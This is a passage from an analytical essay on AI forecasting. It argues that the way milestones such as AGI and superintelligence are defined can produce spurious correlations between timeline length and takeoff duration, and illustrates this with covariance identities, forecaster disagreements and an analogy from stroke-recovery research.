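# How milestone definitions create artificial correlation between AI timelines and takeoff speed

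## Timelines, takeoff and the milestones that mark them

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually include two numbers. The timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a named milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly human-level AI, but people use the term for different levels of ability. The takeoff duration is the time between two milestones, typically from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff is called fast if this duration is short and slow if it is long.

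Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival usages, Bostrom measured takeoff as the clock time between a roughly human-level system and one vastly more capable than all of humanity's intellect combined. He called takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Forecasters now often call a takeoff of just under a year "fast", which Bostrom would have called moderate.

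People who work with AI timelines and takeoff speeds tend to believe that the two are related, for instance that if AGI comes soon, superintelligence will follow quickly. Knowing where these numbers come from helps in judging whether that's true.

### Two marks on one curve

Suppose today's best AI system scores 0 on a test of capability, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. The trajectory is this path of capability over time, before any milestones are marked on it. Someone then sets two thresholds, calling a score of 40 AGI and a score of 70 ASI. AI crosses the first after four years and the second after seven, so the timeline to AGI is four years and the takeoff duration is three.

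If somebody else finds 40 too lenient and sets the AGI threshold at 50, the timeline grows to five years and the takeoff shrinks to two, even though the AI has the same score in every year as before.

The mathematics is short. Write x(t) for capability at time t. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical study of AI that speeds up its own development, defines the first-crossing time of a threshold y as

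T(y) = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y},

which is the earliest moment at which capability stands at y or above. ("Earliest" matters only if capability can dip: a milestone stays passed even if the score later falls back.) The timeline is then T(AGI threshold), and the takeoff duration is T(ASI threshold) minus T(AGI threshold).

Burtsev notes that this construction separates the positions of AGI and ASI on the scale from the dynamics that carry AI from one to the other, and that his results concern the dynamics and take the positions as given. On his scale, 0 is the present and 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm. He puts AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80 but calls both values illustrative, and nothing in his equations favors 0.50 over 0.45. Most published forecasts don't separate thresholds from dynamics in this way. Someone who predicts "AGI in 2030" combines a trajectory and a threshold in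 one date, and a listener can't separate them without knowing the threshold.

A single capability score is a simplification. Burtsev describes his x as a local coordinate for research capability rather than a universal measure of intelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts a related objection to threshold-based definitions of takeoff from the researcher Tobias Baumann. He argued that AI will probably pass humans in some domains long before others, so there may be no single moment when it becomes "human-level". Baumann preferred to track how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world economy rises. His objection is good, and it makes the problem of placement worse, because anyone who wants one AGI date must also decide how to weigh the domains against each other.

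### The ladder of milestones

The most detailed set of marks in current use belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI comes to automate AI research, the main rungs run as follows:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its entire coding staff.
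- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can do all of AI research and development, with judgement about which experiments to run that matches the top human researcher's.
- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive task.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

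Some of this order follows from the definitions. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so it can't arrive before the first AC. The link between research ability and general ability is looser, and the group describes its translation between the two as very rough.

The lower milestones also have more everyday definitions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes AI as an Automated Coder if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For SAR, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has the company choose between automated researchers with no humans and the best human research team in the world with no AI.

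All of these milestones are cut points on a continuum, and their exact positions are choices. The model counts an AI as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States when placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The threshold could have been 90%, and superintelligence could have required one and a half times the margin instead of twice. These conventions are reasonable, and some choice was necessary. But with a smaller margin, ASI would come sooner and takeoff would be shorter on exactly the same path of progress.

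There are good reasons to place milestones near AC and SAR. The AI Futures Project points out that new dynamics emerge at both. Once AI does all the coding, for example, further progress depends much more on how well it chooses experiments and how much computing power is available to run them. But the model uses the same formulas throughout, and capability doesn't jump when it passes a milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the same point about AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, calling the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

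"AGI" has no fixed place among these milestones. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term, except as a loose reference to the whole group, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, treat it as a family of related concepts. Forecasters also start takeoff at different milestones. The AI Futures Project often measures it from AC to ASI. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts the time to AC or SAR as "timelines" and starts takeoff only at SAR. The period between AC and SAR is therefore often part of takeoff in the AI Futures Project's usage but part of the timeline in METR's.

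This matters more as the milestones get closer together. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If the whole takeoff lasts about a year, a difference of a few months in its starting point is a large share of its length.

### What it means for the two numbers to move together

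Covariance and correlation are the standard measures of whether two quantities move together. For each case in a collection, we subtract the average timeline from the case's timeline and the average takeoff duration from its takeoff duration, then multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if cases with later-than-average AGI tend to have longer-than-average takeoffs, and negative if they tend to have shorter ones. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of each quantity gives the correlation, which has no units and lies between −1 and +1.

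"Shorter timelines go with faster takeoff" describes a positive correlation between timeline length and takeoff duration, because a faster takeoff takes less time.

All of this depends on what the cases are. They might be forecasters, each contributing one timeline and one duration. Or they might be runs of a simulation, in which one forecaster's model plays out thousands of times with different settings. The invented test from above shows how far apart the answers can be:

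| Case | Points gained per year | AGI threshold | ASI threshold | Timeline (years) | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10 | 30 | 70 | 3 | 4 |
| Forecaster B | 10 | 40 | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Forecaster C | 10 | 50 | 70 | 5 | 2 |
| Run 1 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Run 2 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 5 | 40 | 70 | 8 | 6 |

Across the three forecasters the correlation is −1, so those who expect AGI sooner also expect a slower takeoff. They agree completely about what AI will do and would predict the same score for any given year. They differ only over which score to call AGI. Across the three runs, the thresholds are fixed and the pace of progress varies, which gives a correlation of +1, with earlier AGI followed by a faster takeoff.

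Real data is messier than this because forecasters disagree about progress as well as words. Even when they share a definition, though, their medians can differ by far less than the range of dates within one person's forecast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder under one shared definition. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, a spread of 26 months. Lifland's own distribution ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th, a range of 43 years. Their November update supersedes these dates, but the August figures still illustrate the difference in scale. A correlation computed within Lifland's forecast would draw on a much wider range of dates than one computed across the three forecasters' medians.

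The AI Futures Project found a positive correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff across its simulation runs. It measures takeoff speed by b, the ratio of the time each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes to the time the previous doubling took, when only the AI's judgement about experiments is improving. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. b was below about 0.7, the value from the group's earlier and more aggressive model, in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027.

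The group gives two reasons for the correlation. Some settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after full coding automation, so a run that draws a high value gets an early date and a quick takeoff. The forecasters also set the model to correlate how fast coding improves with how fast research judgement improves, so some of the correlation in the results was assumed from the start. That assumption may well be right, but the 35% mainly reflects what the forecasters believe about AI. Kokotajlo, who co-authored the model, isn't sure the correlation is correct. He partly expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

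Across people, the pattern seems to be the opposite. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to use the term for something milder, which lengthens their estimate of the takeoff that follows. Forecaster A represents this group.

### Why the combination matters

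The timeline is how long we have to prepare, and the takeoff duration is how long we will have to react. According to Bostrom, a slow takeoff would let governments respond to developments as they happened and let developers test each somewhat stronger system before building the next, while a takeoff of hours or days would allow neither. Planned Obsolescence traces a range of policy disputes to takeoff duration. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all the others. Much of the case for alarm depends on the lead growing that much.

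Timelines also affect how valuable different strategies are. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, gives examples. Backing candidates for junior political office is worth more if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, when they may have risen to influential posts, whereas detailed plans built on safety techniques that are ready now are worth most if AGI comes soon.

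Some strategies depend on a particular combination of timeline and takeoff speed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman laid out a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest quadrant. Part of the reasoning was that shorter timelines make a slower takeoff more likely, because they leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that new AI methods could exploit all at once. This claimed correlation matters to a company deciding how fast to build, because hurrying now gives it more time later only if the correlation is real. Otherwise, hurrying just reduces the time to prepare.

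Cotra, by contrast, expects that a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline to fully automated science. The AI Futures Project's simulation runs support her view, while Kokotajlo's worry about accumulated computing power supports Altman's. Both mechanisms could operate at once, and the correlation would then show only their net effect. Some of these people may also be describing different parts of the same curve.

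Timelines and takeoff durations are really coupled if one cause in the world changes both while the thresholds stay fixed, as a faster pace of research does in the three runs above. If the correlation instead comes from where people put the thresholds or how they combine the dates, it is a definitional artifact, and no lab or government can act on it.

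## AGI as the start or the end of takeoff

Two of the best-known definitions of takeoff put AGI at opposite ends of it. For Nick Bostrom, takeoff begins when AI reaches roughly human level. In Tom Davidson's 2023 economic model, takeoff ends at about that point. The choice affects correlations because a faster takeoff ends earlier, given the same start date. So even if takeoff speed is unrelated to when takeoff begins, earlier AGI will correlate with faster takeoff if "AGI" marks the end of takeoff, but not if it marks the start.

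### Two places to put AGI

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the takeoff chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his curve of AI capability. The curve passes human level first, then a "crossover" after which the AI itself contributes most of the inputs to further progress, then the level at which one system matches all of human civilization, and finally strong superintelligence. Takeoff runs from human level to strong superintelligence, and Bostrom notes that it could be very quick even if it takes a very long time to begin.

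Davidson measured an earlier stretch. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts takeoff when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends it when that share reaches 100%. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. AGI, in his usage, is AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which puts it at the end of takeoff. (Full automation also takes enough computing power to replace every human worker, so it may come a little after the first AGI.)

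Davidson knew he was departing from Bostrom, but thought the bigger disagreement was over how long it takes to get from AI that is below human level but hugely impactful to AI at human level. He called the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary", though a few one-off successes such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, and at 50% it might already be transforming the world. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind his summary considers other measures, such as the time from 5% to 20% annual economic growth. It also considers ending takeoff in the year when the world could run ten billion AGIs, which would probably put the first AGI inside takeoff.

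Even with the percentages fixed, the length of takeoff depends on which tasks they refer to. Davidson's median estimate is three years for tasks in the general economy and five years for tasks in software and hardware research. The estimates differ because he expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. By the time AI could automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress would be faster.

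Davidson also forecast the period Bostrom calls takeoff, from AGI to superintelligence, and his best guess was that it would last less than a year. He therefore expects takeoff to last about three years by his own definition and less than one by Bostrom's.

Most older definitions don't mark off a duration like this. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom", in which a single system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. Robin Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy double in months, but he denies that one project would pull so far ahead and rejects the idea that AGI is an invention with a date. Eric Drexler expects many specialised AI services and treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. Barnett's own "continuous takeoff" is any path roughly in line with past trends, and Paul Christiano's definition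 compares successive doublings of economic output. Some people expect "no takeoff", meaning that growth never speeds up very much. They have no takeoff duration to include in a correlation, and leaving them out changes the sample.

Recent work mostly measures takeoff between two AI milestones, but the milestones vary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify agreements that restrain AI development, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, a gap of 18 months if development runs at full speed. That endpoint exceeds Davidson's standard for AGI. The last column below uses his standard for all but Bostrom, and the final two entries are rough.

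| Source | Takeoff starts at | Takeoff ends at | Where AGI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Strong superintelligence | At the start |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate 100% | At the end |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | At or near the end |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | In between |
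| METR | Superhuman AI Researcher | Superintelligence | Probably near the start |

### Why the end date carries the duration with it

Let A be the time from now until takeoff starts, D its duration, and E the time from now until it ends. Then E = A + D.

Two rules about covariance are enough to work out the rest. The covariance of a sum with some quantity is the sum of the separate covariances, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. So

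Cov(E, D) = Cov(A + D, D)
= Cov(A, D) + Cov(D, D)
= Cov(A, D) + Var(D).

Moving from the start date to the end date adds Var(D), which is positive unless the duration is the same in every case. Going the other way, D = E − A, and

Cov(A, D) = Cov(A, E − A)
= Cov(A, E) − Var(A).

These identities hold for any interval, whether it's an AI takeoff or a train journey.

To illustrate the extra term, suppose takeoff will start in either two or eight years and last either one or five years, with all four combinations equally likely. The start date then has a standard deviation of three years and the duration a standard deviation of two.

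| Start (A) | Duration (D) | End (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 |

Takeoffs that begin in two years are as likely to be short as those that begin in eight, so the correlation between the start date A and the duration D is 0. But short takeoffs end six years from now on average, and long ones end ten years from now, because the long ones last four years longer.

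The covariance of E and D is therefore Var(D), which is 4. Because A and D are independent, their variances add, so Var(E) = 9 + 4 = 13. The correlation between the end date and the duration is

4 / (√13 × 2) ≈ 0.55.

In these four cases, the timing of AGI is unrelated to takeoff speed if "AGI" means the start of takeoff, but earlier AGI has a moderately strong correlation with faster takeoff if it means the end. The correlation comes from the choice of definition, since takeoffs that start early in these cases are no faster than those that start late.

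The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the two parts are. When start and duration are independent, the correlation of the duration with the end date is

SD(D) / √(Var(A) + Var(D)),

where SD is the standard deviation. If the duration is a third as uncertain as the start date, this comes to about 0.32. If they're equally uncertain, it's 0.71. And once takeoff has begun, A is no longer uncertain and the correlation is exactly 1, because every extra month of takeoff puts off the end by a month. So this artifact gets stronger as the start of takeoff comes closer, provided that people remain unsure how long it will last.

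### When the sign changes

So far the start date and the duration have been unrelated. Suppose instead that a later start brings a somewhat faster takeoff, as Kokotajlo's worry about accumulated computing power suggests. If the correlation between A and D is −0.4 and their standard deviations are still three and two years, their covariance is −0.4 × 3 × 2 = −2.4. Adding Var(D) = 4 gives a covariance of +1.6 between E and D, and a correlation of +0.28. Defining AGI as the end of takeoff therefore makes later AGI appear to bring slower takeoff, even though later starts actually bring faster takeoff.

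| Correlation of duration with start date | Correlation of duration with end date |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.22 |
| −0.4 | +0.28 |
| 0 | +0.55 |
| +0.4 | +0.76 |
| +0.8 | +0.93 |

The correlation changes sign whenever Cov(A, D) is negative but smaller in size than Var(D). With these standard deviations, this happens for any start-date correlation between about −0.67 and 0. For a given set of cases, the correlation with the end date is always at least as high as the correlation with the start date.

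Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In Burtsev's baseline without self-improving AI, a single rate r sets both dates, with AGI arriving after 1/r years and superintelligence after 4/r years. Takeoff from AGI to superintelligence therefore lasts three times as long as the wait for AGI, which would be 72 years given his baseline of 24 years to AGI. If only r varies, the length of takeoff has a correlation of +1 with either date.

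A real negative relationship can also be strong enough to appear whether AGI marks the start or the end of takeoff. Davidson found that if he held the difficulty of building AGI fixed in his model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. In these scenarios, a shorter takeoff means that AI able to speed up research arrives later, so the start of takeoff must move back five years. For the same two-year reduction in takeoff, a researcher who dates AGI at the start would therefore report a five-year delay, while one who dates it at the end would report a three-year delay. The first identity accounts for the difference: 5 × (−2) + 2² = 3 × (−2).

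A cutoff on the end date creates a different distortion. Davidson's published takeoff speeds are conditional on full automation by 2100, which sensibly avoids averaging over takeoffs that never finish. But a cutoff like this first removes long takeoffs that start late. If we drop the one case out of the four above that ends after more than ten years, the correlation between start date and duration falls from 0 to −0.5, while the correlation between end date and duration stays positive, at about 0.19. In Davidson's model, the distortion would be small if few simulated takeoffs ran past 2100.

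### Mixing the two conventions

The identities compare two dates for the same interval. Moving from Davidson's definition to Bostrom's changes the interval as well as the date.

Suppose two researchers agree that "AGI" means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, and they run one simulation together. Each run gives dates for 20% automation, AGI and superintelligence. The time to 20% automation has a standard deviation of three years, the time from there to AGI has a standard deviation of two years, and all the intervals are independent. One researcher follows Davidson and measures takeoff from 20% automation to AGI, while the other follows Bostrom and measures it from AGI to superintelligence. The correlation between the AGI date and the length of takeoff is 0.55 under the first definition and 0 under the second. The researchers could therefore publish opposite answers to "does early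 AGI mean fast takeoff?" even though they agree on every date in every run.

It is easy to make a mistake with the dates as well. In 2023 Davidson's model had a median AGI year of 2043. A reader used to Bostrom's definition might add the three-year takeoff and expect superintelligence in 2046. But those three years come before AGI. Davidson's own estimate for what comes after was less than a year, which points to 2043 or 2044. (Adding medians like this is only approximate, but the double counting would be wrong with any kind of average.)

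The definition of AGI creates a similar problem for people planning for "short timelines", meaning AGI within five years. If AGI is the end of takeoff, only one of the four cases above qualifies, and its takeoff lasts one year. If AGI is the start, two cases qualify, and one of them has a five-year takeoff. A planner using the first definition will concentrate on fast takeoffs and a planner using the second won't, even if neither has made an error.

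One reviewer of Davidson's draft anticipated this kind of confusion and, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, asked for consistent definitions of takeoff and its starting point, with an explicit warning at every change: "Don't expect the reader to keep track of this stuff." That seems right, and the warning is needed even more when the definitions come from different authors. A correlation between "AGI timelines" and "takeoff speed" is hard to interpret unless its author says which milestones start and end takeoff and which date went into the calculation.

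### The same arithmetic in stroke research

According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios with a shared denominator can have a correlation of around 0.5 even if the underlying quantities are random. He thought researchers should always state how much of this "spurious correlation" their results contained. Correlating a starting value with the change from it raises a closely related problem.

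Stroke researchers ran into this problem when they compared patients' impairment soon after a stroke with their later recovery. Many studies reported that the early score predicted 80 to 90% or more of the variance in recovery, which is extraordinarily high for human behaviour. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, pointed out that recovery is the later score minus the early score, so the early score is on both sides of the comparison. Even if the two scores are unrelated and equally variable, the early score has a −0.71 correlation with recovery. It would then appear to explain half the variance in recovery, even though it can't predict a patient's later score.

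If the early score stands for the start of takeoff, the later score for its end, and recovery for its duration, this is the second identity with Cov(A, E) set to 0. With the same data, a forecaster who dated AGI to the start of takeoff would find a correlation of −0.71 between AGI date and takeoff duration, while one who dated it to the end would find +0.71.

Hope and colleagues showed how misleading the correlation could be by reanalysing data from 30 real patients, first all together and then without seven who had not recovered as the rule predicted. Removing the seven strengthened the correlation between early score and recovery from −0.49 to −0.95, which made recovery look almost perfectly predictable. But the correlation between early and later scores fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so the patients' actual condition had become slightly harder to predict.

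A correlation of this kind can still reflect a real relationship. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, accept the formula but argue that it mainly shows that zero is the wrong benchmark. If early and later scores are unrelated and equally variable, the correct benchmark is −0.71. Using methods that allow for this, they found real links between early impairment and recovery in several datasets.

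Forecasters should compare any correlation between takeoff's end date and its duration with the value expected if the start date and duration were unrelated. With standard deviations of three years for the start date and two years for the duration, that value is 0.55, so a simulation result of 0.55 is no evidence that the two are linked. For takeoff, it makes sense to take "unrelated" to mean that the duration is independent of the start date, because a start date independent of the end date would generally let some takeoffs finish before they began.

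### If the end date is the one that matters

Someone could accept all of this and still reasonably care most about the end date. Davidson believes that by the time AI could automate all cognitive work, it very likely could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. Safeguards against that need to be ready by E at the latest, whenever A occurs. A planner who comes to believe that this deadline is close should also expect a shorter takeoff. In the four-case example, a takeoff that ends in three years always lasts only one year.

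The positive correlation is useful for predicting how long takeoff lasts from when it ends. The best straight-line prediction has a slope of Cov(E, D) / Var(E) = 4/13, so for each additional year until the end of takeoff, we should expect takeoff to last about 0.31 years longer.

But a government can't use that number to predict what would happen if it delayed the end of takeoff by a year. Postponing the start and changing nothing else would leave the length of takeoff the same, while slowing progress once takeoff was under way would make it a full year longer. The slope of 0.31 is an average of these two effects, 0 and 1, weighted by how much the start (nine thirteenths) and the duration (four thirteenths) contribute to the uncertainty about the end date. To choose between the policies, the government would need to know how each one works, which it can't learn from the correlation.

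Other decisions depend on when takeoff starts. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a reason to care about how long takeoff lasts, besides the time it leaves to react. Safety research may be most valuable on systems similar to the ones that will later be dangerous, and those systems exist only late in the process. For purposes like these, a year before takeoff and a year during it differ in value, even though each adds one year to E.

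The milestone that a piece of advice refers to also matters. Forethought defines its timeline scenarios by when AI research and development becomes fully automated. It judges that direct work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if this happens towards the early end of a range of two to ten years, and that funding has the most if it happens towards the later end. Full automation of AI research is the end of takeoff when Davidson measures takeoff in research tasks, but roughly the start of takeoff for METR. A donor applying Forethought's advice to someone else's forecast therefore needs the date of full automation, whether the forecaster calls it the start or the end of takeoff.

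*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further and argues that extra time during takeoff is worth having even if it means less time beforehand. In the purest version of that trade, takeoff starts a year earlier and lasts a year longer, so E doesn't change. Across a set of such trades, the correlation between start date and duration would be −1, but a forecaster who recorded only end dates would see no difference between them. Whether an AI company can make this trade is a causal question, and the essay's case for it rests partly on the compute overhang that Altman also cited.

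## When forecasters mean different things by AGI

A forecaster who uses a milder meaning of "AGI" will give it an earlier date and, if their date for superintelligence stays the same, a takeoff that is longer by the same amount. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that people with the shortest timelines tend to use milder meanings, which suggests that this happens often. She gives no survey data, but at least one prominent forecast fits. In December 2024, according to Time, Sam Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

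Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. But his company, OpenAI, had an agreement with Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, and OpenAI didn't expect any profit until 2029. A system could be capable of earning that much before it did so, so it could still meet the contract's definition by Altman's date. Still, an OpenAI executive who switched from Altman's usage to the contract's would probably have given a later AGI date and a shorter takeoff, without changing any view about the technology.

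### Has AGI already arrived?

Arguments about whether AGI already exists can reveal differences in meaning, because everyone involved can try the same models. Around the end of 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, because the model couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. In her view, AI agents already surpassed human experts on one-off tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, partly because they were poor at learning on the job. People who agreed about everything Opus 4.5 could do could still side with Ball if they counted tasks, or with Cotra if they counted whole jobs.

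In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Todd takes OpenAI's definition to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. He thought AI was clearly not there yet, and it didn't meet the other main definitions he checked either. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with skilled humans. They call it "competent AGI" if it matches the median, "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th percentile, and superintelligence if it beats all of them. A group including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio scores AI on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% as the human level, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

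Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we now have generally intelligent artificial systems. Johnson of UC San Diego explains that the researchers sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judge that the best language models have passed both. The top tier, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they don't think a system needs to reach it to count as AGI.

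More announcements followed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't worked out that way.

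Days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year. He made the first in March, pointing to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Between the two, in August, he called the milestone senseless.

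AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Even people who agreed on a test could disagree about whether an AI had passed it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose goals the AI must work out for itself, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from earlier steps. If the threshold for AGI were 80% on this test, the choice of software would determine whether AGI had arrived by the time of Astra or came later.

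The earliest date for AGI comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he thinks we got AGI "when we started to have language", and in a 2023 essay he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig described the language models of the time as AGI. He also notes that some people use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. Under their definition, takeoff from AGI to superintelligence has zero length because the two milestones are the same.

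Among people who think AGI is already here, the arrival dates range from 2023 or earlier to September 2026. Nearly all of this spread of more than three years must come from what they mean by "AGI". They can't disagree much about the trajectory over that period, because it is in the past and anyone can look up what the models of 2023 could do.

Most of them still treat superintelligence as distinct from AGI. Chen and colleagues give it a separate tier, and Brockman offered no date for it in his interview. In December 2025, Altman said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that "we built AGIs", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He proposed focusing on superintelligence instead, and suggested defining it as a system that would do better than any person, even one with AI assistance, at being president of the United States,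 running a major company or leading a very large laboratory.

Once someone has put AGI in the past, every month without superintelligence adds a month to their takeoff. A person who dates AGI to 2023 must already accept a takeoff of at least about three years, which would count as slow by current standards, however explosive they expect the next year to be. Altman no longer sounds as though he expects a long wait. Fortune (2026) reported that he said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word for the point at which technological progress accelerates out of control.

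### A milestone with less room for argument

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" and proposes another milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on. The population would be self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz and turn it into chips, put up new buildings, and eventually invent new technology as their materials ran short.

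She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find this absurd, and she considers that an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. Ball and Cotra could compare their dates for self-sufficiency even if they still disagreed about whether to call Opus 4.5 AGI.

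This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run power plants but humans still ran them, the AI population wouldn't yet be self-sufficient. Cotra accepts this because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate themselves quickly, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding at most a couple of years. Someone who expects a slower rollout will give a later date, but because they disagree with her about what will happen, not about what the milestone means.

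One objection is that the replacements for AGI are vague too. Cotra concedes that there will probably be a period when nobody is sure whether the AIs are self-sufficient, because a few humans still have jobs and it isn't clear how replaceable they are. Other milestones that refer to AI's consequences have the same problem. People could argue for years over whether AI could take over the world, or whether it has made half of all workers permanently unemployable or merely unemployed.

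More exact milestones have a different drawback. If a forecaster has to say when AI could do 99% of today's remote jobs, the answer may depend on whether the law or personal preference reserves the last few jobs for humans, which has little to do with why anybody wanted the forecast. The forecaster would then need a second forecast to get from that date to the one that matters.

I think the objection is right that no milestone removes the problem, but that doesn't make them all equally bad. The effect on the correlation between timelines and takeoff depends on how many years a milestone's vagueness covers. If AI passes through a vague milestone in six months, the vagueness can shift a forecast by only about six months. The vagueness of "AGI" has already covered more than three years, and AI had not yet reached Todd's threshold when he wrote.

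Cotra's post on takeoff instead fixes the start date. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, measured at the old human pace, these fields will make in each calendar year. On a fast view, centuries' worth of progress arrives within weeks or months once AI has become superhuman. On a slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely not to slow down. All three views start from the same event in the same year, so their differences cannot come from different meanings of AGI.

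### What the disagreement does to a correlation

To see how large the effect can be, choose some fixed level of capability as a reference. For each forecaster, let A be the time until AI reaches that level, D the time from there to superintelligence, and E = A + D the time until superintelligence. A forecaster whose AGI threshold is higher or lower than the reference reports a date that differs from A by δ years (δ is the Greek letter delta):

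A′ = A + δ.

A milder meaning makes δ negative and a stricter one makes it positive. The date of superintelligence stays the same, so the takeoff duration that this forecaster reports is

D′ = E − A′ = D − δ.

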